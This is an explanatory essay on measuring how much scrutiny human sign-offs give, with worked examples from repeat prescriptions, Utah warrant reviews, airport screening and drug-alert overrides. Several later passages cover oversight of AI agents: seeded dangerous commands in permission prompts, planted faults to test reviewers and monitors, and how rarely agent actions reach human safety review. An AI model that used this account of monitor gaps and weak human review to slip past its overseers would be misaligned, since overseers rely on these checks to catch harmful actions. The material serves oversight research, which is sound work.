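# How much checking human sign-off contains, measured before an AI replaces it

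## What is a human sign-off supposed to do?

A sign-off is a recorded human approval that a rule requires before a decision takes effect. Sign-offs are common in medicine, where pharmacists verify orders before a drug leaves the pharmacy, second nurses countersign doses, and doctors approve repeat prescriptions. Banks, employers and public agencies use them too. The main purpose of a sign-off is to stop some bad decisions before they do harm by giving them a second look. A signature also establishes who is accountable for the decision, but this is a separate benefit because it doesn't depend on the signer having checked anything.

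Take the repeat prescription. A patient has used ramipril, a common blood-pressure drug, for years and asks for another three months' supply. Her request lands in a doctor's queue with thirty others. Her latest blood test, which sits on a different screen, shows a high potassium level, and ramipril can push potassium higher still. For the doctor's approval step to protect her, four things have to happen:

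1. The doctor looks at the part of the record that holds the problem, meaning the blood test as well as the request.
2. The doctor detects the fault, by connecting the potassium level with the drug.
3. The doctor acts on it: refuses the request, changes the drug or rings the patient.
4. The outcome changes, so that she does not simply go on taking the tablets.

The chain can break at any of these steps. The doctor may never open the blood test, may see the number without recognising a problem, or may notice the problem and approve anyway because the patient has run out of tablets and the clinic is running late. In all three cases the log holds the same entry, a name and a time next to the word "approved". A careful review of a sound request would have left that entry too. If the chain breaks at the fourth step, the log may show a refusal even though a pharmacy supplies the tablets from an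 earlier authorisation.

A signature is evidence only that somebody signed. *Scrutiny* is the examination a reviewer actually gives a case, as distinct from the record of the review. A *nominal check* is a sign-off that is recorded but changes few or no outcomes.

### Counting the errors a sign-off removes

The four steps translate into a short formula:

**errors removed = cases × error rate × catch rate × share of catches acted on**

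The error rate is the share of cases that are already faulty when they reach the reviewer. The *catch rate* is the share of those faulty cases that the reviewer detects, so it covers both looking and detecting. A doctor who opens the relevant results in 60% of the faulty cases and recognises the fault in half of those has a catch rate of 30%. The last factor covers both acting and changing the outcome, if an action counts only when it removes the fault.

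Some made-up numbers show how quickly the product shrinks. Suppose a practice handles 10,000 repeat requests a year and 200 of them (2%) are faulty. With a catch rate of 30%, the doctors notice 60 of the faulty requests. If they act effectively on 80% of what they notice, the sign-off removes 48 errors and lets 152 through.

Because the factors multiply, one weak factor limits what the others can achieve. If the doctors acted on only a tenth of the faults they noticed, perfect detection would still remove just 20 errors out of 200. A low error rate also limits how many errors review can remove. If the ordering software already blocked most faults, so that only 10 in 10,000 reached the doctors, even a flawless reviewer could remove no more than 10. That sign-off might well count as a nominal check, and the reviewer would not be to blame. We can't tell from a low number of errors removed which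 factor is low, and the remedy depends on the factor. It could be more time per case, better training, more authority to refuse, or perhaps nothing.

The formula leaves out *needless stops*, which are sound cases that a reviewer or system wrongly blocks or queries. The example has 9,800 sound requests, so a reviewer who wrongly stops 5% of them delays 490 patients to prevent 48 errors. Whether that is a good trade depends on how bad the errors are and how long the delays last. A catch rate means little without a needless-stop rate, because a reviewer can catch every fault by refusing every request.

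### Why the approval rate settles nothing

Organisations usually have their approval rate to hand, because they can calculate it from any log of decisions. A rate of 98% doesn't by itself show whether reviewers are rubber-stamping or the incoming work is good, though it looks like the first to a critic and the second to a manager.

Stay with 10,000 requests, 200 of them faulty. A perfect reviewer stops the 200 and approves the other 9,800, which is 98%. A reviewer who reads nothing and rejects 2% of requests at random also approves 98%. On average, this second reviewer stops four faulty requests and 196 sound ones. Plenty of other reviewers arrive at the same figure:

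| Reviewer | Faulty cases stopped | Needless stops | Faulty cases let through | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds every fault | 200 | 0 | 0 | 98% |
| Finds half the faults and wrongly stops 100 sound cases | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98% |
| Rejects 2% at random | 4 | 196 | 196 | 98% |
| Stops only sound cases | 0 | 200 | 200 | 98% |

An approval rate becomes informative once somebody knows the error rate from another source. If 2% of 10,000 requests are faulty and the doctors approve 99.8%, they stopped 20 requests, so the check removed at most 20 of the 200 faults, or 10%.

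Even the ceiling depends on which actions are logged as approvals. A doctor who corrects a wrong dose before signing has removed an error, but many systems would record this as an approval. Anyone working from such a log needs the edits as well as the refusals.

### The check as written and the check as practised

The *baseline as written* for a human check is the performance assumed in the rule or professional standard. The *baseline as practised* is the measured performance of the existing check under ordinary conditions, including the usual queue and interruptions. A rule that requires a doctor's review doesn't include a catch rate, and readers can easily assume one close to 100%.

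The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, described a gap of this kind in hiring. *Meaningful human involvement*, part of the ICO's findings on automated recruitment tools, includes a case study in which software scores each candidate red, amber or green. The hiring manager is trained to review all the scores, but in practice concentrates on the greens, may look at some of the ambers, and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. Most of the employers the regulator dealt with believed that their managers were making the decisions with help from the tool, but the evidence it saw suggested otherwise.

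Scrutiny in that process varies with the colour of the score. The most likely fault in the red pile is a good candidate whom the software underrated, and the catch rate for that fault must be close to zero. An average catch rate over all candidates would hide this.

The choice of baseline matters as soon as somebody proposes an AI for the step, as in Utah, where the state has let an AI renew some prescriptions. Go back to the 200 faulty requests and suppose that an AI would remove 120 of them. Against the check as written, which in theory removes all 200, the AI looks dangerous. Against the check as practised, which removes 48, it would prevent another 72 errors a year. Patients currently get the second check, so only the second comparison describes what would change for them. (The AI's figure has to come from practice too, and both sides need their needless stops counted.)

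Few organisations know how much checking their sign-offs contain in practice. Finding out takes deliberate work, such as timing reviews or planting known faults among the cases. Research on AI oversight has a similar gap. In *LAAF*, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) reviewed 122 studies on accountability for applications built on large language models. They found that writers regularly invoke human oversight without stating who reviews, on what evidence, and with what authority to overrule, and that the governance literature does not measure oversight. The review concerns AI systems and offers little evidence about older sign-offs, but comparing the two requires measurements of both.

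### What the law counts as real review

Data protection law treats decisions made by machines alone differently from decisions made by people, so it has had to define when a human's part in a decision is real. These rules cover only some sign-offs. They don't apply when a doctor approves a request that a colleague wrote by hand, but they can apply when a doctor approves an AI's recommendation about a patient, and the quality of the review then becomes a legal matter.

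The central EU provision is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018. It restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law, with tighter conditions where the decision uses health data. According to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, the scope of Article 22 depends mainly on the word "solely". Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2017 require human involvement to be meaningful, so a reviewer who approves every score without examining it does not take the decision outside Article 22. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice added, in a case about the credit bureau SCHUFA, that a credit score can itself be the automated decision if the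 lender who receives it draws strongly on it, so Article 22 can apply even when a person is involved later in the process.

Regulators do enforce the article. In October 2026 the European Data Protection Board published *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary of a case that began with complaints from 171 French drivers. Between 2018 and 2022 Uber's systems had automatically deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings. Uber has appealed. The Dutch authority found those decisions fully automated, so the case gives little guidance on the harder question of how much a human has to do before a decision stops being solely automated.

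Article 22 may change. The European Commission proposed amending it in a package known as the Digital Omnibus, but an early compromise text among the member states appeared to drop that amendment, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The member states settled their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), and will next negotiate with the European Parliament. The existing article applies until those negotiations produce a law.

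Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to build them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to disregard or override an output, and to stay aware of their own tendency to trust the machine too much. These requirements do not apply yet. Chaturvedi and colleagues give the original date of 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation of July 2026, available on the EU's legal database, EUR-Lex, postponed the high-risk rules. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that fall under EU safety legislation, including medical devices. The amendment did not change the wording of Article 14, but it allows the Commission to limit the article's application to some product AI where the product legislation already protects people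 at least as well.

The UK has gone furthest in writing the idea into statute. On 5 February 2026, section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the UK's version of Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D. Organisations may now take many significant decisions by machine alone if they inform the people affected and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act still prohibits this for health data and other sensitive categories, with limited exceptions, so an AI that renewed prescriptions with no real human review would need to fit one of those exceptions. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision".

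The same Act contains a looser test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the decision. A reviewer who clicks "approve" without reading has had that opportunity, so a nominal check would pass this test, though it should fail the general one.

Ministers can define meaningful involvement further by regulation. For now the most detailed account is the ICO's draft guidance of 31 March 2026, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) ("ADM" is automated decision-making). It says the human should review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome, be able to influence that outcome, have the discretion and authority to alter the decision, have suitable training, and take the relevant data into account. These criteria largely match the four steps in the prescription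 example. They apply to every decision, so occasional spot checks are not enough. On this reading the hiring manager who glanced at the red candidates did not review them, and the regulator classed those rejections as solely automated even though a person had clicked the button. The guidance may still change, since in November 2026 the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

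Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) reported the regulator's view at the time that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system *and* cannot show that they genuinely assessed its outputs. The second condition is needed because a reviewer of a very good system should agree with it nearly always, so a high approval rate alone doesn't prove that the review is token.

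These legal tests concern whether the reviewer had the authority, competence and information, and used them. None includes a catch rate, so a doctor who opens every record, weighs every recommendation and still misses half the faults would probably satisfy the British criteria.

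## How can the scrutiny behind a signature be measured?

Sign-off records don't show what share of errors reviewers catch, so an organisation has to measure it another way. It can time its reviewers, compare their approval rate with a known error rate, re-review a sample of their cases, watch them work, plant errors for them to find, or remove the check from some cases and see what changes. Timing is easy where the software already keeps timestamps, but it gives little evidence of what the reviewer noticed. Removing the check is the most direct way to test whether it changes outcomes, but it is also the hardest method to arrange.

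### Time logs

Many electronic systems record when a reviewer opens a case and when they decide it. The interval between the two is the most time the reviewer can have spent on the case. If it is too short for anyone to read the file, the reviewer didn't read it.

One study applied this method to American judges. Police who want to search a home or a phone usually need a warrant from a judge, who reads the officer's sworn statement (the affidavit) and decides whether it gives good enough reason to expect evidence of a crime. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, Harvard Law Review, 2025) analysed 33,465 warrant applications that Utah police filed electronically between March 2017 and January 2020. Judges approved more than 93% of applications at the first attempt and 98% in the end. The median review took three minutes and three seconds, and about one in ten took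 a minute or less.

A quick review can still be thorough if the document is short, so the researchers also counted words. The median approved affidavit had 979 words, which would take an average adult about four minutes to read. Judges who read everything should also take longer over longer documents, but the correlation between length and review time was only 0.069, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The researchers concluded that judges skimmed at least half of the approved affidavits or left parts of them unread.

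Time logs can overstate or understate how much checking a judge did. The clock keeps running while the judge takes a phone call, so some reviews were shorter than the logs show. But an experienced judge also knows which passages are the same in every affidavit and can skip them. The facts of each case had a median length of 465 words, which takes about two minutes to read. A judge who read only the facts of a typical affidavit could have finished within the median approval time of two minutes and fifty seconds. The study tested several such explanations, and the overall results barely changed. For example, leaving out drink-driving cases, which use near-identical forms, raised the median approval time by only 21 seconds.

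The Utah courts dispute the findings. They told KSL NewsRadio (*Researchers question time spent approving search warrants*, 2026) that they had pointed out inaccuracies in the data almost a year before publication, and that their own figures show an average of about 12 minutes per warrant. That average doesn't necessarily contradict the study, whose three-minute figure is a median. The mean in the study's data was nearly 23 minutes, or 9 minutes once the researchers removed 17 reviews that had supposedly lasted more than 60 hours. A few files left open overnight can raise a mean a lot, so the median is the better guide to an ordinary review.

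A time log works best as evidence that scrutiny was missing. A reviewer who approves a ten-page file in ten seconds can't have checked it carefully, but spending ten minutes on it doesn't show that they found anything or even looked in the right place.

### Approval rates and counts of caught errors

An approval rate has to be compared with the error rate among the requests, which is often hard to get. De Figueiredo and colleagues say they don't know what share of the Utah applications deserved approval, so the 98% approval rate they found can't show by itself that the judges approved too many. The same limit applies to the 97% approval rate that Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports for users of Claude Code, a programming agent that asks permission before it acts.

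The approval rate also depends on which attempt is counted. In Utah it rose from 93% on the first attempt to 98% on the last, partly because officers revised applications that judges had turned down. Some of those revisions may have fixed real faults, but they would be missing from a log of final outcomes.

Organisations often count the errors their reviewers intercept, but this count doesn't show what share of errors the reviewers catch. Suppose a hospital pharmacy logs 300 interceptions in a year. The pharmacists caught 97% of errors if doctors made 310, but only 10% if doctors made 3,000. The log is the same in both cases because nobody records unnoticed errors. Some come to light later through an injury or a complaint, but these are few and unrepresentative. A rise from 300 to 400 interceptions could likewise mean better checking or worse prescribing.

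### Re-reviewing a sample

A second review of cases that have already passed can show how many errors the first review missed. The sample should be random, and the second reviewer should be blinded to the first reviewer's decision, because knowing that a case was approved would suggest that it is fine.

In the earlier example of the practice with 10,000 repeat prescription requests, the doctors stopped 48 requests, all assumed here to be faulty, and approved the other 9,952. A second doctor examines 500 of the approved requests and finds 8 that should have been stopped. At that rate, 1.6%, about 159 of all the approved requests were faulty. The doctors therefore stopped 48 of roughly 207 faulty requests, or 23%. Because this estimate rests on only 8 missed faults, the true share could be anywhere from about 13% to 37%, allowing for chance.

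This calculation assumes the second doctor is infallible. If she finds only half of the remaining faults, the true number is about 318, and the share that the sign-off stopped drops to 13%. She may also have less information than the first doctor, who perhaps knew the patient, and the two may disagree on matters of judgement.

De Figueiredo and colleagues read a random sample of approved affidavits. Some were unconstitutionally vague, some rested on uncorroborated evidence, and some contained important errors that the judge had missed. These flaws are stronger evidence of weak review than the timestamps, because judges let them through. But the researchers could obtain only the text of approved affidavits, so they knew the outcome of every case they read and could not check how many refusals were mistaken.

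### The two-reviewer estimate

The overlap between two imperfect reviewers can show how much both of them missed. Suppose two reviewers examine the same batch of cases separately. The first finds 30 faults, the second finds 40, and 20 faults are on both lists. So the first reviewer found 20 of the second reviewer's 40, which is half. If the first reviewer is equally good at finding all the other faults, then those 30 are half of the total:

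**estimated faults = 30 × 40 ÷ 20 = 60**

The first reviewer's catch rate is 30 out of 60, or 50%, and the second's is 40 out of 60, or 67%. Together they found 50 different faults, so both missed about 10. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking the fish in one catch and counting how many marked fish turn up in the next.

The method assumes that the faults one reviewer finds are no easier than average for the other to find. Shared blind spots break this assumption. If the batch also contains 20 faults visible only on a screen neither reviewer opens, both lists and the estimate of 60 stay the same. But the true total is now 80, so the first reviewer's catch rate is 37.5% instead of 50%.

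The reviewers don't have to be completely blind to anything for the problem to arise. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives the mathematics for a software builder and a checker. Let *b* be the chance that the builder introduces a fault in a given situation, and *t* the chance that the checker misses it. The share of situations in which a fault escapes both is

**P(escape) = average of *b* × average of *t* + covariance of *b* and *t***

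When the same situations are hard for both, the covariance is positive and more faults escape than one would expect from the two separate rates. Ghanem builds on older work in software engineering, including an experiment in which 27 people independently wrote programs that tended to fail on the same inputs.

The same term distorts the two-reviewer estimate. If there are 100 faults, and each reviewer catches 80% of the 50 easy ones and 20% of the 50 hard ones, each finds 50 faults, a true catch rate of 50%. The expected overlap is 32 easy faults and 2 hard ones, 34 in all. The formula then gives 50 × 50 ÷ 34, or about 74 faults, and a catch rate of 68% instead of 50%.

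The estimated catch rate can also come out too low. If one reviewer concentrates on doses and the other on drug interactions, their lists overlap too little. But reviewers in the same job usually have the same training and look at the same screens, so it is safer to treat the estimate as an upper limit.

### Watching reviewers work

An observer can record things that no log contains, such as which documents the reviewer compared and how often someone interrupted. Researchers used this method to study how nurses double-check doses, because the chart shows two signatures however thorough the check was.

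Observation can also test a time log. De Figueiredo and colleagues describe a 1985 study in which researchers attended 84 warrant proceedings and found a median length of two minutes and twelve seconds. An observer would notice if the judge left the room, so this figure avoids the main weakness of the Utah timestamps. It is still slightly shorter than the Utah median, which makes it harder to blame the Utah result on faulty data.

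*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) combined observation with planted defects. It recorded each time people supervising a coding agent went back to the instructions, ran the program or edited the code. In one task the agent's program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, and participants had to notice this, correct it and confirm that the correction worked. Of the extra checks they made, 35 produced evidence that could have exposed the planted defect and five concerned unrelated risks, but even good evidence did not always lead to a repair. Participants resolved 27.8% of the defects in the first round and 51.4% in the second. Unlike a catch rate, a step-by-step record of this kind shows whether a participant failed to notice a defect, correct it or confirm the correction.

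People tend to be more careful when an observer is watching. Observers can reduce this effect by staying until people are used to them, but that makes an already expensive method more expensive. Observers also see only behaviour, so they can't tell whether a pharmacist who looks at a label for four seconds is checking it or thinking about something else.

### Seeded errors

A *seeded error* is a known fault that a tester places among real or simulated cases. The tester knows how many faults went in, so the catch rate is the number caught divided by the number placed. Some tests are covert. For example, a tester may hand a pharmacy a prescription that the pharmacist ought to stop. In live work, somebody has to be ready to retrieve the error before it does harm.

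Anthropic ran a large test of this kind with 1,053 paid software testers. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one harmless permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers refused it, a catch rate of 13.6%. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Anthropic published the result to support an automated check that it sells as part of the product. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than real users, and the announcement doesn't report how many harmless commands they refused. Even so, 13.6% is far too low to assume that a click on "approve" means somebody has read the command.

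Most organisations will have far fewer seeded errors, and small tests leave wide margins of error. If reviewers catch 60 of 100 seeded errors, the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true rates that fit the result, runs from about 50% to 69%. A test of that size can't distinguish a reviewer who catches two thirds of errors from one who catches half. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many errors.

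A score of zero leaves room for doubt as well. A reviewer with a true catch rate of 10% would miss 30 errors in a row about 4% of the time, because 0.9 multiplied by itself 30 times is 0.042. A result of none out of 30 is therefore still just about compatible with a catch rate of 10%. In the prescription example that would mean noticing 20 faulty requests a year, which some patients would be glad of. (A handy rule for a score of zero is to divide three by the number of seeded errors, which gives the highest plausible rate.)

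All of this assumes that each error is a separate trial. We learn less about the profession from a hundred errors divided among five pharmacists than from a hundred errors divided among a hundred pharmacists. A large sample also can't correct for unrealistic errors. To detect this problem, Ghanem suggests dividing the checker's miss rate on faults the builder really makes by the miss rate on faults somebody else has planted. If pharmacists miss 30% of planted errors but 45% of the errors doctors actually make, the ratio is 1.5, and the test with planted errors understates how often they miss real errors.

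### Catching more or flagging more

A reviewer's catch rate depends partly on *sensitivity*, the ability to tell faulty cases from sound ones. It also depends on how much suspicion the reviewer needs before stopping a case, which psychologists call the *criterion*. Signal detection theory separates the two by counting needless stops as well as catches. Its usual measure of sensitivity is

**d′ = z(catch rate) − z(needless-stop rate)**

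where *z* converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 80% becomes 0.84. The three reviewers below all have a d′ of about 1.7:

| Reviewer | Catch rate | Needless-stop rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reluctant to flag | 50% | 4.5% |
| In between | 80% | 20% |
| Quick to flag | 95% | 48% |

The reluctant reviewer can tell good cases from bad as well as the other two can, but a manager who saw only the catch rates might mistakenly send this reviewer for more training. Encouraging the reviewer to query more cases would raise the catch rate but also cause more needless stops.

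The distinction matters because people become more reluctant to flag when faults are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* summarises the first experiment on the subject, in which Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target. When the share of images containing the target fell from 50% to 1%, people went from missing 7% of targets to missing 30%. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites studies that found the same effect in radiologists and airport security officers, so training doesn't remove it.

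Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets became rare, searchers' criterion shifted by about 1.8 standard deviations towards answering "nothing there", while their sensitivity did not reliably change. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest effects. Searchers also look at fewer objects when targets are rare and are quicker to answer that there is no target, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. If document reviewers behave the same way, a short review time may partly result from a long run of sound cases.

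These experiments used pictures, and a doctor checking a prescription is mostly reading, so the size of the effect in sign-offs is uncertain. Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift when people learned after every image whether they had been right. Reviewers in most sign-offs seldom learn what they missed, so the effect could be weaker at work than in the laboratory.

If half of the test cases contain errors, the catch rate will probably overstate how many errors reviewers catch in real sign-offs, where faults are usually rare. People in Wolfe's experiment found 93% of targets when targets were common and 70% when they were rare.

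### How seeding changes the reviewer

Airports have routinely used seeded errors for years. Under a system called threat image projection, software inserts a picture of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that many countries require it. A screener who spots the false threat immediately learns that it was a test, and one whose monthly score falls below the standard has to take remedial training. The scores are classified, so outsiders can't tell how well the screeners do.

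The planted threats may also make screeners better at finding real ones. Becker and colleagues tested this with students who searched for a letter that appeared in only 10% of displays. Adding displays that always contained a target raised detection of the ordinary targets. In one experiment with two possible targets, detection of the one that made up 80% of the planted cases rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection of the other rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be chance. The benefit appeared even when participants got no feedback, so the researchers think planted targets work mainly by making that kind of target seem more common.

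Seeding errors improves safety, but it also raises the performance the test is supposed to measure, especially for the kinds of error the tester planted. A pharmacist who has just seen three tenfold overdoses will be looking for a fourth, and may pay no more attention than before to a drug interaction. If the organisation plans to keep seeding permanently, the higher catch rate fairly describes its new routine. If the test is a one-off, the catch rate will probably fall back afterwards, so the result overstates how much the ordinary check catches.

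Testers can limit the distortion by seeding errors slowly. In the practice with 10,000 requests a year, 100 seeded errors spread over twelve months would raise the share of faulty requests from 2% to about 3%. The same 100 errors in a single month would raise it to more than 12%, and the doctors would surely notice. However, slow seeding takes a year to produce one catch rate, with a margin of error of nearly ten points either way.

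Other research gives less reason to expect large gains in safety. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to help people find rare targets. Only one worked, which was to insert short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, and it also increased false alarms. In Becker's first experiment false alarms stayed below 2.2%, but the task was easy, so little could be mistaken for a target. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having a second person read the images.

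### Proposals for people who oversee AI

In 2026, several authors proposed applying these measurements to people who approve the actions of AI systems. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a bank may claim that a person approves an agent's material actions only if the logs support it. The logs should show that reviewers take time over approvals and sometimes edit or reject what the agent proposes. The bank would also occasionally inject harmless but wrong proposals and count how many the reviewers stop, with software blocking any they miss. If approval is reflexive, the bank would have to classify the agent as more autonomous than its settings suggest. The paper is a working draft, but the principle is sound because it bases the classification on how reviewers check in practice.

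Ghanem lists similar indicators: the catch rate on seeded faults over time, the median review time against the time available, and the reviewers' override rate against the machine's measured error rate. He argues that an operator who never overrules a machine with a non-zero error rate isn't reviewing, but this doesn't necessarily follow when the operator has seen few decisions. If the machine errs once in 1,000 decisions, there is a 61% chance that a reviewer's first 500 contain no errors.

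*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes reporting the share of seeded flaws that get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers, along with the time from an agent's action until a person repairs the damage. The combined miss rate is useful for judging the whole system but is little help in judging the human reviewers. If monitors caught 95% of the flaws and humans caught none, the combined miss rate would still be only 5%. The paper also puts the share of agent activity that reaches dedicated human safety review at less than 0.01%, so even an excellent human catch rate would apply to very few cases.

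### Removing or randomising the check

The remaining method measures the result of sign-off rather than the reviewer's behaviour. An organisation sends a random half of its cases through the usual sign-off, lets the other half go ahead without it, and counts the faults that take effect in each group. Because the split is random, other differences between the groups should even out. The comparison covers everything from the review to the outcome, including faults that reviewers caught but nobody acted on and refusals that somebody later got around.

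Anthropic's figures show why the random assignment matters. Among Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users were not randomly assigned to a mode, and people who choose manual approval may do riskier work. The sample also excludes sessions that the safety systems failed to flag. The seeded test is better evidence because the people and the automated check reviewed the same commands.

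Randomised trials need many cases when errors are rare. In the prescription example, 2% of requests would be faulty without the sign-off and 1.52% with it. A trial with the usual 80% chance of detecting that difference would need nearly 12,000 requests in each group, which would take the practice more than two years. A trial that counted injured patients would need many more, since most faulty prescriptions injure nobody. Where the law requires the sign-off, or an error could kill, researchers will not get permission to drop it. A hospital might still be able to compare two signatures with one, or a check before the drug goes out with a check an hour later.

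Such a trial can also miss part of what the check does. Doctors may write prescriptions more carefully because they know a pharmacist will read them, or less carefully because they expect the pharmacist to catch mistakes. If doctors don't know which prescriptions will skip the check, they will write them all with the same care, and the trial will not detect either effect. To measure these effects, the hospital would have to remove the check from whole departments, tell the doctors, and wait long enough for their habits to change.

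## What do override rates for drug alerts show?

Prescribing software warns doctors when an order looks unsafe. An *override* is a clinician's decision to proceed despite such a warning. Researchers have counted overrides since about 2000 and often find rates near 90%. A high rate doesn't prove that clinicians ignore the warnings, because many warnings are wrong and overriding a wrong one is the right decision. Researchers have to look at the patients to tell good overrides from bad ones.

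With these alerts, unlike with a queue of repeat prescriptions, the software checks the order first, and the doctor then decides whether to accept or override the alert. The doctor isn't a neutral judge of the alert, because it challenges the doctor's own order.

### From order to override

The software compares each new order with the patient's record, using a database of rules that hospitals often buy from a specialist company. The rules cover allergies, interactions between two drugs, duplicate drugs, unusual doses, and drugs that are risky because of the patient's age or poor kidney function. Some systems also show "formulary" alerts, which suggest a drug from the insurer's or hospital's preferred list.

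*Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (Cho, Slight and colleagues, 2014) describes how one such rule worked in 36 primary care practices linked to two Boston hospitals. The software used the patient's age, weight and latest blood test to estimate how fast the kidneys were clearing creatinine, a waste product. If the rate was below 50 millilitres a minute and the drug was on a list of risky ones, the software changed the suggested dose or frequency and offered a link to alternatives. If a doctor ordered the diuretic hydrochlorothiazide for a patient with a clearance below 30, for example, the software offered furosemide instead. The designers had already switched off the rules for mild kidney impairment to spare doctors the less important warnings.

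Some alerts interrupt the doctor, who has to change the order, cancel it or click past the warning to continue. Others are passive. They show a line of text beside the order, and the doctor can carry on without responding. The log records the alert and what happened to the order. It may also include a reason, which the doctor usually picks from a short list.

These reasons are weak evidence of how carefully the doctor considered the warning. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020), a systematic review of 23 studies, found that the most common ones are "will monitor" and "patient tolerated before". Nobody can confirm from a log that any monitoring followed. In a study summarised on PSNet, the US government's patient safety site, 53% of providers gave no clinical justification for overriding alerts about critical interactions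 (*Reasons provided by prescribers when overriding drug–drug interaction alerts*, 2011). Some doctors enter a reason that leaves the matter to a colleague, who may never learn of it because other users often can't see the reasons (Wright, McEvoy and colleagues, *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*).

### How often clinicians override

In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. Published rates for interaction alerts alone range from about 55% to 98%.

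Two meta-analyses have pooled override rates for drug interaction alerts. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) combined 16 studies and found a rate of 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of 85% to 95%. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reported 79.8%, with an interval of 73.0% to 86.7%. The spread between individual hospitals matters more than the gap between these two figures. In the 2024 analysis, an estimated 100% of the variation between studies went beyond chance (I²). Each pooled figure averages over very different software, patients and rules, so it is a poor guide to the rate at any particular hospital.

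Most of these rates come from logs, but Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018), in *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*, watched prescribers on three cardiology wards in an English hospital. The prescribers overrode 69% of 199 alerts, well within the range from other studies.

Logs can understate how often doctors override alerts. In an emergency department in Seoul, the override rate was 61.9% according to the log, which treated an alert as heeded if the doctor removed the order. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, later read the patients' records for 382 alerts from the same department. They also counted an override if the doctor placed the same order again within 48 hours. The log counted 182 of these alerts as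 heeded, but in at least 155 of those cases the patient was prescribed the same drug anyway. The override rate in the sample was 92.9%, but this isn't an estimate for the whole department because the researchers chose 20 kinds of alert that doctors often overrode.

Logs can also make doctors look more careless than they are. A team led by Allison McCoy at Vanderbilt University studied 487 alerts about patients with sudden kidney injury. As HealthExec reported in *JAMIA: High alert overrides, low adherence hinder CDS success*, providers at first overrode 82% of the alerts but changed or stopped 47% of the drugs within 24 hours. Some may have wanted to see another blood test or talk to a colleague first. A log of only their first responses would have counted these delayed changes as overrides.

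### Wrong warnings

Most overrides can be appropriate even when the override rate is very high. Clinicians at one American health system overrode 81% of allergy alerts for hospital patients and 77% for outpatients, and independent reviewers judged more than 96% of the overrides appropriate (PSNet, 2019).

The patient's record often explains why an alert was overridden. In six intensive care units at a Boston hospital, the painkiller acetaminophen (paracetamol) set off more of the overridden allergy alerts than any other drug. Reviewers examined 99 cases where the drug matched an entry in the patient's allergy list, and in 89 the entry was for a combination product, such as acetaminophen with the opioid oxycodone. A patient who reacted to the opioid could probably take acetaminophen safely, but the software couldn't identify which ingredient had caused the reaction.

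The same units had other false alarms. When a doctor replaced one blood thinner with another, the software warned about giving both because it still counted the first as active. About half of the overridden kidney alerts concerned electrolytes such as potassium chloride and magnesium, and the researchers considered those warnings clinically insignificant. The hospital had recently replaced its own carefully tuned software with a commercial system, after which the number of alerts rose about fivefold. Override rates for some types of alert also rose, but this doesn't show that the doctors had become careless.

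### Overrides in Boston's clinics

To find out how many overrides are wrong, researchers have to examine patients' records for a sample of them. Slight, Nanji and colleagues did this for the primary care practices of two Harvard teaching hospitals in *Overrides of Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Primary Care Clinics* (2013). Over three years, doctors and other prescribers overrode 82,899 of 157,483 alerts, or 53%. The researchers reviewed 600 of these overrides against written criteria for each type of alert and judged 53% of the 600 appropriate on average.

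The two identical percentages are a coincidence and measure different things. Out of 1,000 alerts:

- Prescribers override 530.
- About 281 of those overrides are right (53% of 530).
- About 249 are wrong.
- Prescribers heed the other 470.

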